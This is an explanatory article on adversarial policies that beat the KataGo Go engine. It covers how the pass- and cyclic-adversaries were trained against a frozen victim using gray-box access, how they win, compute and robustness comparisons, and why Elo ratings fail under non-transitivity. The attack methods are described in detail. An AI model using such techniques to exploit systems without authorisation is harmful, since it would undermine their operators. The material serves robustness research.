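# Narrow specialists and generally weaker attackers: how weak opponents beat stronger AI systems

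## The Go programs that beat KataGo and lose to novices

An AI system can be far better than any human at a task and still lose repeatedly to an opponent that is bad at it. The best-documented case comes from the board game Go. In 2022, researchers from MIT, UC Berkeley, McGill University and FAR AI, an AI safety group, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best of these programs won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a setting well beyond the best human professionals. Human amateurs, including novices, beat that same program.

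The results form a circle: KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, novices beat these programs, and these programs beat KataGo. Game theorists call this pattern non-transitivity. It could not occur if skill at Go were a single quantity, like height. The *attacker* is the party trying to make another system fail, and the *victim* is the system under attack. The two attackers here, the pass-adversary and the cyclic-adversary, are named after the ways they win.

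### Go and the KataGo engine

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because an enemy stone in either one would have no liberty of its own. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who holds more of the board wins, counting both their stones and the empty territory they surround.

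David Wu, a programmer and amateur Go player, published KataGo in 2019, building on the methods of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that KataGo's central neural network takes a board position and produces two main outputs, candidates for the next move and an estimate of how likely each player is to win. The network can play on its own by choosing one of these candidates, and the 2022 version playing this way was about as good as a top-100 European player.

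Search makes it much stronger. Before each move KataGo tries out promising moves, then promising replies to them, and so builds a tree of possible continuations, running the network on the new positions it reaches. The number of positions it examines this way is its number of *visits*. The search walks down the tree from the current position, and at each position x where it is KataGo's turn it takes the move, leading to a position c, with the highest value of

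V(c) + α · P(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average win estimate over the positions searched so far beneath c, P(c) is the network's probability for the move, S is the number of positions already in the tree from a given point down, and α is a constant. The left-hand term favors moves that have done well so far, while the right-hand term favors moves that the network rates highly and the search has barely explored, and shrinks as S(c) grows. On the opponent's turns the search does the reverse and takes the move that looks worst for KataGo. When the visits run out, KataGo plays roughly the move it explored most.

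KataGo learned all this through self-play, using search to choose its moves in games against itself. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search selected and the side that won. The network plays better with search than without it, so it always has a slightly stronger player to imitate, and the cycle repeats over millions of games. Wu took the name from *kata*, the martial arts exercise that a student practices without an opponent.

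There was some reason to expect a program trained like this to be hard to exploit. Idealized forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and in practice self-play should expose any weakness that is easy to find, so that training removes it. Professionals and hobbyists had also used KataGo for three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weaknesses they later found.

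### Training against a fixed victim

The attackers could only place a stone or pass, like any other player. Their advantage was *gray-box access*, which means they could run KataGo's network on any position and use the output, but could not see its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). KataGo also stayed fixed while the attackers learned. Both conditions hold for anyone who can run a copy of the engine they want to beat.

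KataGo trains by self-play, in which one program plays both sides. The attacker was trained by the same method, except that it played against a frozen copy of the victim. Only the attacker's own turns went into its training data, since the victim's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

Wang and colleagues also changed the search. An ordinary search predicts the opponent's replies with the program's own network, which makes sense when the program is playing itself. Whenever the victim was to move in the search tree, their search instead ran the victim's network and drew a reply from its move probabilities. On the attacker's own turns, it used essentially the formula above. A normal engine drops a plan once it finds a good answer to it, but an attacker with this search can keep a plan that any competent player would refute, as long as KataGo's network assigns the refutation a low probability.

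The prediction is accurate only for a victim that plays directly from its network. A victim that searches will reply better than predicted. The team built a second version that runs the victim's whole search at every such position, but the compute it needs rises in proportion to the victim's visits, and they trained both attackers with the first version. In play, both attackers normally used 600 visits per move.

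Each attacker started from a network with random weights. Gray-box access ruled out copying KataGo's weights, and a random start also pushed training toward finding weaknesses rather than producing another strong Go player. But a random network loses almost every game to a top engine and learns little from losing. The team therefore trained against a sequence of increasingly strong victims, which was possible because KataGo's developers had released snapshots from its entire training history. For the cyclic-adversary, the sequence began with eleven snapshots playing without search, from an early, weak one to the strongest network of 2022. It then used that strongest network with increasing amounts of search, up to 131,072 visits. The attacker moved to the next victim whenever it won more than half its games, or more than three quarters in the later stages.

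A training run of this kind could simply produce a better Go player than KataGo, which the team said they would have hesitated to call an attack. They therefore tracked the computing used in training, which stayed well below what KataGo's own training used, and looked for the circle described above. Amateurs beat both attackers, so the attackers did not win by being better than KataGo at Go in general.

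### The pass-adversary

The pass-adversary wins by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. When people play, they agree at the end which stones are hopeless and remove them before counting. Computer programs normally use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which skip this step and give neither player points for an empty region that touches stones of both colors. The pass-adversary secures one corner and leaves stray stones inside the area that KataGo surrounds. A human would probably consider the game won for KataGo and pass. KataGo's network also passes, the attacker passes in reply, and the game ends. The attacker scores its corner, but KataGo gets no points for its large area because the attacker's stones are still inside it. This worked in 99.9 percent of games against the 2022 network without search.

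Some observers suspected that KataGo lost on a technicality because it was following human etiquette and not playing by the rules under which it lost. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional human-like features, and that the rules matched its training and settings. This is correct, but Wu estimated that a modified form of those rules made up only a few percent of KataGo's training data, or perhaps 10 to 20 percent counting close variants, so KataGo had relatively little training in the conditions the pass-adversary exploited.

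The trick is also fragile. When KataGo searched just 8 visits per move, the pass-adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent, but it rose back to 88 percent when the adversary used the computationally heavy search that models the victim exactly. The team also wrote a patch that forbids KataGo to pass until passing can no longer change the result, and the pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly in ordinary play. The patched network won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

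### The cyclic-adversary

The researchers then repeated the procedure against the patched KataGo. The resulting attacker, the cyclic-adversary, plays nothing like the pass-adversary, and it beats KataGo whether or not KataGo uses search.

| Version of the 2022 network | Victim's visits per move | Games | Cyclic-adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Unpatched | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
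| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The games against the unpatched network are an important check because the patch has a flaw. In some Go positions, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass, but the patch can prevent KataGo from passing. In a separate experiment, the team trained an attacker that beat the patched network by setting up such positions but lost to the unpatched one. The cyclic-adversary does slightly better against the unpatched network than against the patched one, so its wins do not come from the patch.

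In a cyclic game, the attacker first places a group of stones where KataGo can surround it. KataGo does so, which is usually a good idea in Go, and its surrounding stones join into a closed ring. The attacker then builds a second line of stones outside the ring, so that the ring lies between the attacker's inner and outer stones, and fills the ring's liberties one by one. According to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring and does not take them. The attacker then fills the last liberty and captures the entire ring.

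In one game the team posted on *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker played black against the patched network, which was not using search, and won by 106.5 points after 385 moves. The board has 361 points, and games between top engines are usually decided by one or two.

KataGo's estimates of its own chance of winning are badly wrong in these positions. For most of a typical game, the estimate stays above 99 percent. It then collapses, often only one move before the capture, when KataGo can no longer save the ring. In some games it swings back and forth first. In one game that the team picked at random, it jumped repeatedly between moves 248 and 272, while the two sides kept recapturing on the same spot. The attacker's estimate of its own chances changes much more slowly and is less extreme.

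Wu thinks the network goes wrong by applying rules of thumb that work well for ordinary groups. For example, an eye is usually false, meaning it will not protect a group, if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to it. This test can give the wrong answer for a group that loops back on itself. Such groups are rare in self-play, so the network has had little chance to learn the exception. In Wu's account, it extrapolates from ordinary groups and misjudges the looped ones. He adds that humans sometimes make the same mistake but tend to understand the exception once someone explains it.

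Search does not save KataGo, even though the capture is only a few moves ahead. The formula above suggests why. Search concentrates its visits on moves that the network rates highly and on lines that it scores well. If the network treats the ring as safe, a move that rescues it looks like a wasted turn and gets few visits until the danger is very close. More search makes KataGo judge the decisive positions more accurately, but it lowers the attacker's win rate slowly. Raising the visits from 4,096 to ten million, about 2,400 times as many, cut the rate from 97.3 percent to 72 percent. The lower figure comes from only 50 games, so it could be off by about a dozen points in either direction. To finish those games in reasonable time, the team also split the search over 1,024 parallel threads, which makes play somewhat weaker for the same number of visits. Ten million visits would be impractical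 in normal play anyway, because they take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

### KataGo since 2022

Wu responded quickly, and since December 2022 a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08 percent, have started from positions with a cyclic attack under way. This worked against the original attacker. According to the team's page *Early adversarial training*, a May 2023 network playing without search beat it in 94.1 percent of games. But when the researchers trained the attacker further against the newer networks, it won 47 percent of its games against that same network at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retrained attackers against later networks. These attackers won 65 percent of games against a December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 56 percent against a May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.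 Both still won by capturing rings, though the ring was larger and more oblong than before against the May 2024 network.

Those seem to be the newest attacks on KataGo with published results, and KataGo has changed since. Its training site lists a new strongest network from March 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* announced that in the summer of 2026 KataGo's developers released networks of a new design based on transformers, the architecture behind large language models. In *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse told the game designer Frank Lantz that the ring trick no longer works on KataGo, and that the trick played no part when Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat the engine two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. Wu was more guarded in an interview with the podcast All Things Go, which Go Magic published in edited form. He said that KataGo now judges the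 vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved.

Transformer layers may make a Go program harder to attack, but they don't make it immune. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) found that mixing them into a Go network cut an attack program's success rate from 70.44 to 23.91 percent, yet Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program and cyclic attacks beat it too. The original cyclic-adversary would very probably lose to the KataGo of 2026. Whether an attacker newly trained against that KataGo would also lose is an open question. There is reason to doubt it, because in 2023 and 2024 each improved network held off the old attacker but lost to a retrained one.

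The cyclic-adversary had less training and a smaller network than KataGo, and it plays worse Go against people. An attacker could be weaker in one of these ways without being weaker in the others. It is also unclear why the cyclic-adversary wins. Specialization is the natural explanation, because it trained against one engine and is good at little else. But it could also win because KataGo has a flaw wide enough that a good all-round player who knew about it could have used it just as well.

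## Weaker in resources: training compute, network size and search

The cyclic-adversary had less of almost every resource than the KataGo network it beat. Its training used about a seventh of KataGo's compute and less than a fiftieth as many games, and its network is nearly fifty times smaller. The attacker also runs KataGo's network during its own search. At the same settings, KataGo uses 326 times as much computation per move as the attacker if that part of the search is counted as KataGo's, and 13 times as much if it is counted as the attacker's.

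The table compares both attackers with the 2022 network. Training compute is given in V100 GPU-days, each equal to one day of computing on a single Nvidia V100, a data-center chip. An evaluation is a single run of a network on one position, and a block is a small stack of the network's layers. Most of the figures come from Wang and colleagues, but the parameter counts and the later estimate of KataGo's compute come from Tseng and colleagues.

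| | Pass-adversary | Cyclic-adversary | KataGo, 2022 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, V100 GPU-days | 20.4 | 2,223 | at least 15,881 (later estimate 21,681) |
| Share of KataGo's training compute | 0.13% (later 0.09%) | 14% (later 10%) | |
| Training games | 92,000 | 1.01 million | 56.6 million |
| Network depth | 6 blocks | 6 blocks | 40 blocks |
| Network parameters | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 46.6 million |
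| Operations per evaluation | 0.70 billion | 0.70 billion | 33.4 billion |
| Visits per move in the main tests | 600 | 600 | no search against the pass-adversary; from no search to 10 million against the cyclic-adversary |

A 6-block network is very small by KataGo's standards. According to KataGo's published training history, the run that led to the 2022 network used 6-block networks to generate games for only about its first 18 hours.

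Search is the only resource of which the attackers sometimes had more than their victims. The pass-adversary examined 600 positions per move, while its victim examined only the one on the board. The cyclic-adversary had the same advantage in the games where its win rate was 100 percent.

### Estimating the training compute

Of the two training compute figures, only the attackers' is close to a measurement. Wang and colleagues used four kinds of GPU, timed how fast each one produced training games, and converted the total to V100 days. They had to estimate KataGo's compute because volunteers had supplied much of it on their own machines. They started from a five-month run that ended in June 2020, for which KataGo's developers had recorded using 28 GPUs for 14 days, 36 for the next 24 days and 46 for the remaining 119.

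28 × 14 + 36 × 24 + 46 × 119 = 6,730 GPU-days

The volunteers continued from the best networks of that run. By the time of the 2022 network, KataGo had about 2.36 times as much training data as at the end of the run, and scaling the run's compute in proportion gives 15,881 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues treat this as a minimum because the volunteers' games used larger networks on average and more search per move. However, KataGo stores its evaluations and reuses them when a position comes up again, which typically saves 20 to 50 percent of the compute for a search. If the volunteers' machines reused more evaluations than the earlier machines had, each new piece of training data took less compute than assumed, and the estimate could be too high.

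Tseng and colleagues later recalculated this figure. They estimated the compute needed per unit of training data from the last 118.5 days of the 2020 run, when KataGo was already using large networks, and added 25 percent for the volunteers' deeper search. This gives 21,681 GPU-days for the same network, and lowers the cyclic-adversary's training compute from 14 percent of the network's to just over 10 percent. The second estimate is probably better, because it accounts for differences that the first left out to be safe.

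Both percentages also overstate the training compute needed to beat KataGo most of the time, because they refer to the final version of the attacker. Wang and colleagues tested earlier versions against the patched network at 4,096 visits. After 750 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 64.6 percent of its games, and after 1,206 it won 94 percent. The last 1,017 GPU-days, nearly half of the total, raised the win rate at that setting by less than two percentage points.

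### Why 2 percent of the games took 14 percent of the compute

Training compute divided by the number of training games is about 24 seconds of V100 time for KataGo (33 on the later estimate), 19 seconds for the pass-adversary and 190 seconds for the cyclic-adversary.

The victim's moves account for the difference. In KataGo's self-play games, both sides use only a moderate amount of search. Training an attacker against KataGo also requires computing KataGo's moves, and the compute per game grows in proportion to the victim's visits. The pass-adversary trained only against victims that did not search, so its games and its compute are similar fractions of KataGo's (0.16 and 0.13 percent). The cyclic-adversary's later opponents did search, and a KataGo move at the highest setting, 131,072 visits, takes 32 times as much compute as one at 4,096. Much of the cyclic-adversary's training compute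 therefore went into KataGo's search rather than into running or adjusting the attacker's own small network.

That compute-heavy last stage did improve the attacker, although the improvement hardly shows at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins by an earlier version, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits, with 25 wins by the finished attacker against KataGo at ten million visits. In each game, a Go expert on the team found the last move at which KataGo could still have won and counted the moves from there to the capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 moves for the earlier version and 8.4 for the finished one. KataGo needs considerably more search to see a trap that closes two moves later, because the number of possible continuations multiplies with every move.

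Compute is the better measure of the resources the attack requires, because anyone who repeats the training also has to run KataGo to generate its moves. The number of games better reflects how much experience the attacker had, and the attacker was much further behind KataGo in games than in compute.

### The cost of a single move

The same problem comes up again when the attacker plays. If only its own network counts, a move takes 600 evaluations at 0.70 billion operations each, against 4,096 evaluations at 33.4 billion for KataGo:

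Attacker: 600 × 0.70 = 420 billion operations

KataGo: 4,096 × 33.4 ≈ 136,800 billion operations

A KataGo move costs about 326 times as much. But this leaves out the runs of KataGo's network with which the attacker's search predicts replies. The turns alternate, so these should come at about half of the visits, and Tseng and colleagues also put them at roughly 300 out of 600. With those evaluations included, the attacker's bill is much larger:

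Attacker: 300 × 0.70 + 300 × 33.4 = 10,230 billion operations

The ratio falls from 326 to about 13, and about 98 percent of the attacker's computation on each move is used to run its victim's network.

On this fuller count, the attacker and KataGo use equal computation per move when KataGo uses about 306 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 network is better than any human beyond 128 visits. By that estimate, KataGo is superhuman and still uses less computation than the attacker between 128 and about 306 visits. Against KataGo without search, the attacker wins nearly every game, but each of its moves takes about 40 to 300 times as much computation as KataGo's, depending on how many rotated and mirrored copies of the board KataGo averages over.

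The second version of the attacker's search, which runs KataGo's whole search at each predicted reply, would need even more compute, around 300 full KataGo searches per move. Wang and colleagues tried simulating only part of KataGo's search on five positions from games against KataGo at a million visits. In each position, the attacker had thrown away a won game. When it simulated 100 visits at each reply, the attacker found the right move in three of the five positions, using at most 60,000 extra evaluations, or 6 percent of what KataGo was using. Getting all five right took 100,000 simulated visits, and at that level the attacker's search uses far more compute than KataGo's.

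The borrowed network should count as the attacker's own resource when measuring the compute an attack needs, since the attacker's hardware has to run it. There is a case for leaving it out when measuring how capable the attacker is by itself, because the attacker is using a copy of a very strong Go player to predict what will happen next. Neither ratio includes the 15,000 or more GPU-days that went into making that copy, or the older KataGo snapshots the attacker practiced against.

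Tseng and colleagues tested three of their later attackers without search, so the attackers never ran the victim's network during play. They still won between 13 and 29 percent of their games against victims using 512 visits, although a victim's move took roughly 24,000 times as much computation as theirs. When the attackers searched with 64 visits, they won 55 to 91 percent. Predicting KataGo's replies therefore helps a great deal, but by the end of training the attacker's own small network has learned enough of the trick to win some games without those predictions.

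The cyclic-adversary did best against KataGo at 4,096 visits when it used only 128 to 600 visits itself. Using more than 600 did not improve its results and may have made them slightly worse.

### Robustness as a price

Tseng and colleagues turn these comparisons into a definition. The *training-compute robustness* of a Go program is the least compute with which anyone could train an attacker that reliably beats it. More exactly, for a program π and a number p between 0 and 1,

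R(π, p) = the smallest training cost of any attacker that wins at least a share 1 − p of its games against π, at a cost per move no higher than π's

The minimum compute is taken over all possible ways to train an attacker. Nobody can try them all, so an experiment can only give an upper limit, which is the compute used to train an attacker that succeeded. Dividing the minimum by the compute used to train π gives the *relative* training-compute robustness, which lets us compare programs of different sizes.

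At p = 0.5, the relative figure can't be more than 1, because an attacker can always repeat π's own training, and a copy of π wins half of its games against π. An attacker that can copy the weights needs no training compute. The definition is therefore useful only for attackers with more limited access, such as the gray-box access in these experiments.

After 750 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 64.6 percent of its games against the patched 2022 network at 4,096 visits. For that network and number of visits, this lowers the limit at p = 0.5 from 100 percent of KataGo's training compute to between 3.5 and 4.7 percent, depending on the estimate of KataGo's compute. The pass-adversary's figure is much lower, at 0.13 percent, but its main test doesn't meet the definition's condition on computation per move, because the adversary used more than KataGo did.

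Tseng and colleagues collected the same figures for their later experiments. Their victims included the KataGo networks of 2023 and 2024 and a version of the 2022 network that they had hardened over nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained the hardened network to beat the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker against it. The attackers all have the same 6-block network as before and use 600 visits.

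| Victim | Attacker | Attacker's share of victim's training compute | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift-adversary | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous-adversary | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big-adversary | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| | | | 65,536 | 56% |
| Hardened network | Atari-adversary | 5% | 512 | 81% |
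| Hardened network | Stall-adversary | 9% | 512 | 91% |
| Hardened network | Ninth-round attacker | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| | | | 65,536 | 42% |

All of these attackers took less compute to train than their victims, but the percentages depend on whether earlier training is counted. Each attacker was trained from an earlier one, and its total includes the compute used for that earlier training. Starting from the earlier attacker, the attack on the May 2024 network took 293 more GPU-days, about 0.7 percent of the 41,511 used to train the victim.

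Tseng and colleagues count compute in a way that lowers the attacker's share against the hardened network. They include in the network's total the roughly 6,300 GPU-days used to train all the attackers it practiced against, and they count the same GPU-days in the total for the ninth-round attacker. If the network's total covers only its own training, the attacker's share rises from 26 to 33 percent.

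Counting only the compute used after the 2022 network was finished, the attackers used more than the defender. Over the nine rounds, training the network to resist took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Defending against a particular attacker takes much less compute than finding a new one. The attackers' compute looks small when it is compared with all the compute it took to make KataGo good at Go.

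The second measure, which Tseng and colleagues call *inference-compute robustness*, is the rate at which a program's win rate against an attacker rises as the program gets more compute to search with on each move. For a set of attackers, they use the slowest rise. For comparison, they have the program play a copy of itself whose compute per move stays fixed. The program is not robust in this sense if extra search helps it much less against an attacker than against this copy.

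By this measure, the attackers in the table differ far more than their training compute suggests. Raising the hardened network's visits from 512 to 4,096 cut the atari-adversary's win rate from 81 to 4 percent and the stall-adversary's from 91 to 5 percent. Going from 4,096 to 65,536 visits cut the ninth-round attacker's win rate only from 59 to 42 percent. Victims needed more search to overcome any of the strongest attackers than to overcome a copy of themselves.

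Wang and colleagues tested whether more search would help KataGo in single positions. They took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the cyclic-adversary, went back to its last chance to win in each, and let it search longer. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of the ten. They then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost to the cyclic-adversary at a million visits, and let it search with a billion. It chose a losing move in all five. Games lost at a million visits are bound to contain hard positions, so we can't infer much from this about how often a billion visits would fail in general, but it does show that a thousand times more search can fail to correct the mistake.

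### When the attacker has more training compute

The attackers described so far had less training compute than their victims. The same kind of attack also appeared when the attacker had more training compute than its victim, a transformer-based Go program that Tseng and colleagues trained from scratch.

The vision transformer took only 563 GPU-days to train. It is slower and weaker than KataGo for the same computation, but at 65,536 visits it plays about as well as top professionals. It won two of three games against professional players, and the team annotated these games on its page *Vision transformer*. The original cyclic-adversary, with no further training, beat it in 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the attacker won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. The original attacker used about 3.9 times as much training compute as the transformer, and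 the retrained one used about 4.7 times as much in total.

These multiples are somewhat idealized. The team trained both programs with an inefficient number format for much of the time, and the figures are estimates of the compute needed without that mistake. Measured by actual GPU time, the retrained attacker used about 2.4 times the victim's compute. The additional training alone took less compute than the victim's training by either measure. But Tseng and colleagues include earlier training when they count compute for all their other attackers, and by that rule this attacker used more than the victim.

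The attacker used more training compute than its victim, but it had a smaller network (1.0 million parameters against 29 million) and searched fewer positions per move (600 against 65,536).

The comparison also shows that training compute is not a reliable measure of general ability. The original cyclic-adversary used nearly four times as much training compute as a program that beats professionals, but it loses to novices.

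### Cheap players that are not narrow

A low share of the victim's compute doesn't prove that the winner is a specialist, either. A program that is good at Go in general can also need little compute if its developers find a better way to train it, as KataGo's did. ELF OpenGo, a Go program from Facebook, won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked among the world's top 30. In 2019 KataGo reached ELF's strength after 19 days on at most 28 GPUs. *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post from Jane Street, the trading firm that supported the project, puts this at roughly 2 percent of ELF's computation, well below the cyclic-adversary's share of 10 to 14 percent.

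KataGo's next run was faster still and passed that level within two weeks on 28 GPUs, or at most 392 GPU-days. Training the cyclic-adversary took more than five times as much compute. That would have been enough to train a superhuman all-round player, so a shortage of compute alone doesn't explain why the adversary plays ordinary Go so badly. However, much of the compute went into running KataGo's search, and a 6-block network was unlikely to reach that level anyway.

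The all-round player trained with little compute would not have beaten the KataGo of 2022. Ratings predict that this older network, which had matched ELF, would win fewer than two in a hundred games against KataGo's later networks. The cyclic-adversary did win, but this difference reflects the state of Go programs at the time, and a better training method could have closed the gap.

Tseng and colleagues report one case where an all-round player beat a stronger-resourced opponent. They matched the ordinary 2022 network against the hardened network, with 4,096 visits on each side. The older network had 77 percent of the other's training compute and won 66 percent of the games. It had never trained against the hardened network and used no trick. Hardening had reduced its opponent's general strength, and the older network was the better Go player.

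The compute figures give an upper bound on the compute needed to beat a particular program. For KataGo, that bound is far below the compute needed to train another KataGo. An efficient all-round player could also be trained within that bound, so whether a winner trained with little compute is weak at Go depends on how it plays against other opponents.

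## Weaker in playing strength: Elo ratings, human ranks and circular results

The cyclic-adversary plays like a novice against people, but if it were judged only by its games with KataGo, it would be the strongest Go player in the world. The Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, gives each player a single number, which cannot express both results.

The physicist Arpad Elo designed the system for chess, and Go players now use it too. Only the differences between ratings matter. Let D be the opponent's rating minus the player's own. The player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

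expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Two players with equal ratings should score 50 percent each. A player rated 200 points below the opponent should score 24 percent, one 400 points below about 9 percent, and one 2,000 points below 0.001 percent, or one win in 100,000 games. After each game, the player's rating changes by a constant, usually 16 or 32, times the difference between the actual and the expected score, and the opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. An upset therefore changes both ratings much more than an expected result does.

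The Elo formula also converts a win rate into a rating difference. The cyclic-adversary's 97.3 percent win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits corresponds to 400 × log10(97.3/2.7), or about 620 points in the attacker's favor.

### KataGo's own rating

Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength indirectly, through a chain of other programs. The first was ELF OpenGo, which had won 20 straight games against professionals. From this record they inferred that ELF would win at least 90 percent of its games against the world's top human, so they rated it 400 points above that player, who then had 3,845 points on goratings.org.

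| Player | Estimated rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo, early network, 80,000 visits | at least 4,245 | 400 points above the top human |
| ELF OpenGo, final network, 80,000 visits | at least 4,395 | about 150 points stronger than the early network |
| KataGo, best 2019 network, 80,000 visits | at least 4,395 | slightly stronger than ELF when both used 1,600 visits |
| The same network, 1,600 visits | 3,561 | less search costs it about 834 points |
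| KataGo, 2022 network, no search | 2,738 | won 27 of 3,200 games against the 2019 network at 1,600 visits |
| KataGo, 2022 network, 8 visits | 3,063 | games between KataGo networks |
| KataGo, 2022 network, 512 visits | 4,500 | games between KataGo networks |

On these figures, KataGo without search plays like a weak professional, and at 512 visits it is more than 600 points above the best human. The starting assumption is a little generous, because 20 wins out of 20 only support a win rate of at least 83 percent at the usual confidence level. Using 83 percent would lower every figure in the table by about 120 points, but KataGo at 512 visits would still be far ahead of the best human.

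The larger assumption is transitivity. The chain works only if a player who beats a strong player is also strong against everyone else, and Wang and colleagues say that their estimate depends on this. The same reasoning gives a badly wrong rating for the attacker. Adding 620 points to KataGo's 4,500 puts the attacker above 5,100, and at that rating it should lose to the world's best human about once in 1,600 games.

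The chain is more trustworthy for KataGo than for the attacker because it consists of games between all-round players, none of which had trained specifically to beat the next, and because ELF played professionals. There is also more direct evidence of a later KataGo version's strength, since Shin Jinseo had a two-stone head start when he beat it in July 2026.

### Novices and the 17 kyu rank

The evidence that the attacker is weak comes from its games with people. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 points as White, according to *Human games*, a page on the team's website. He beat the pass-adversary by much more, 253.5 and 314.5 points, on a board with 361 intersections.

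The team also put the cyclic-adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where anyone could play it for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of around 17 kyu.

Amateur Go ranks on the KGS server run from 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to 9 dan. One rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player gets at the start of the game. A 17-kyu player knows the rules and some basic tactics but is still a novice. A bot running a version of KataGo was ranked 9 dan on the same server. That is 25 ranks higher, a gap much larger than the normal maximum handicap of nine stones.

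The rank may even overstate the attacker's strength. Other Go bots played it on KGS and lost to the ring trick, and if those games counted, they raised its rank above what it would have earned against people alone.

The attacker's moves also look weak. A Go expert on the team analyzed one game against KataGo in which the attacker played poor moves from the start, and KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90 percent before move 10. The expert also looked at ten games that the attacker had lost. In four of them, the attacker could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it let KataGo escape.

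The games against people have an important flaw because the attacker's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. It therefore planned around mistakes that people don't make. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that the attacker would have won many more games with an accurate model of its human opponents, because the attack already works poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

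They did not test this, but it is plausible, because with a better model the attacker would predict that its trap was going to fail, and its small network has learned little else to fall back on. The attacker's results against different KataGo networks offer some support. As training made it better against later networks, it got worse against an early, weak one. The team's expert doubts that the early network recognized the traps. That network made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the stones under attack.

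### Three players in a circle

KataGo beats the novice, the novice beats the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Suppose, for simplicity, that each win happens 97.3 percent of the time and all three pairs play equally often. Every player then scores 0.973 against one opponent and 0.027 against the other, a total of 1 out of 2.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that when all pairs play equally often, Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted total score equals its actual total. KataGo, the novice and the attacker each have an actual total of 0.973 + 0.027 = 1 against the other two. Equal ratings predict the same total, 0.5 + 0.5, so Elo rates all three the same and predicts a 50 percent chance of winning in every game, although the true chance is always 97.3 or 2.7 percent.

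No other ratings would fit either. The attacker would have to be about 623 points above KataGo, KataGo 623 above the novice, and the novice 623 above the attacker, which would put the attacker 1,868 points above itself. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistical model behind Elo, explains that the problem is general, because n players form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own win probability, but their ratings supply only n − 1 independent rating differences. Ten players have 45 win probabilities and only 9 independent rating differences.

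### Ratings depend on who plays whom

The three ratings were equal only because every pair played equally often. The table shows where the ratings would settle if one pair never played each other, with the middle player's rating set to zero.

| Pair that never meets | KataGo | Novice | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice and attacker | 0 | −623 | +623 |
| KataGo and attacker | +623 | 0 | −623 |
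| KataGo and novice | −623 | +623 | 0 |

Any of the three can come first or last without anyone playing differently. In *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) use this kind of example to prove more generally that any fixed schedule connecting all the players leads to exactly one set of final ratings. But if the true win probabilities don't fit a single scale, some other schedule will lead to different ratings.

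Ratings also depend on the mix of players, even when everyone plays everyone equally often. Balduzzi and colleagues note that a player's rating rises if the pool contains many copies of an opponent it beats. Suppose the pool has one KataGo, one attacker and ten identical novices, with the same 97.3 percent margins as before. KataGo is then rated 342 points above the novices and the attacker 342 points below them, which gives the attacker an expected score of 2 percent against KataGo. With ten copies of KataGo and one novice, the attacker is rated 342 points above KataGo and the novice 342 points below it. The novice's expected score against the attacker is then 2 percent, although it nearly always beats the attacker.

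*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of training methods for board games including small-board Go, reports that the Elo ratings of unchanged programs shifted significantly when the set of other programs changed. It therefore mainly uses win rates against a fixed opponent and gives Elo ratings only as a supplement.

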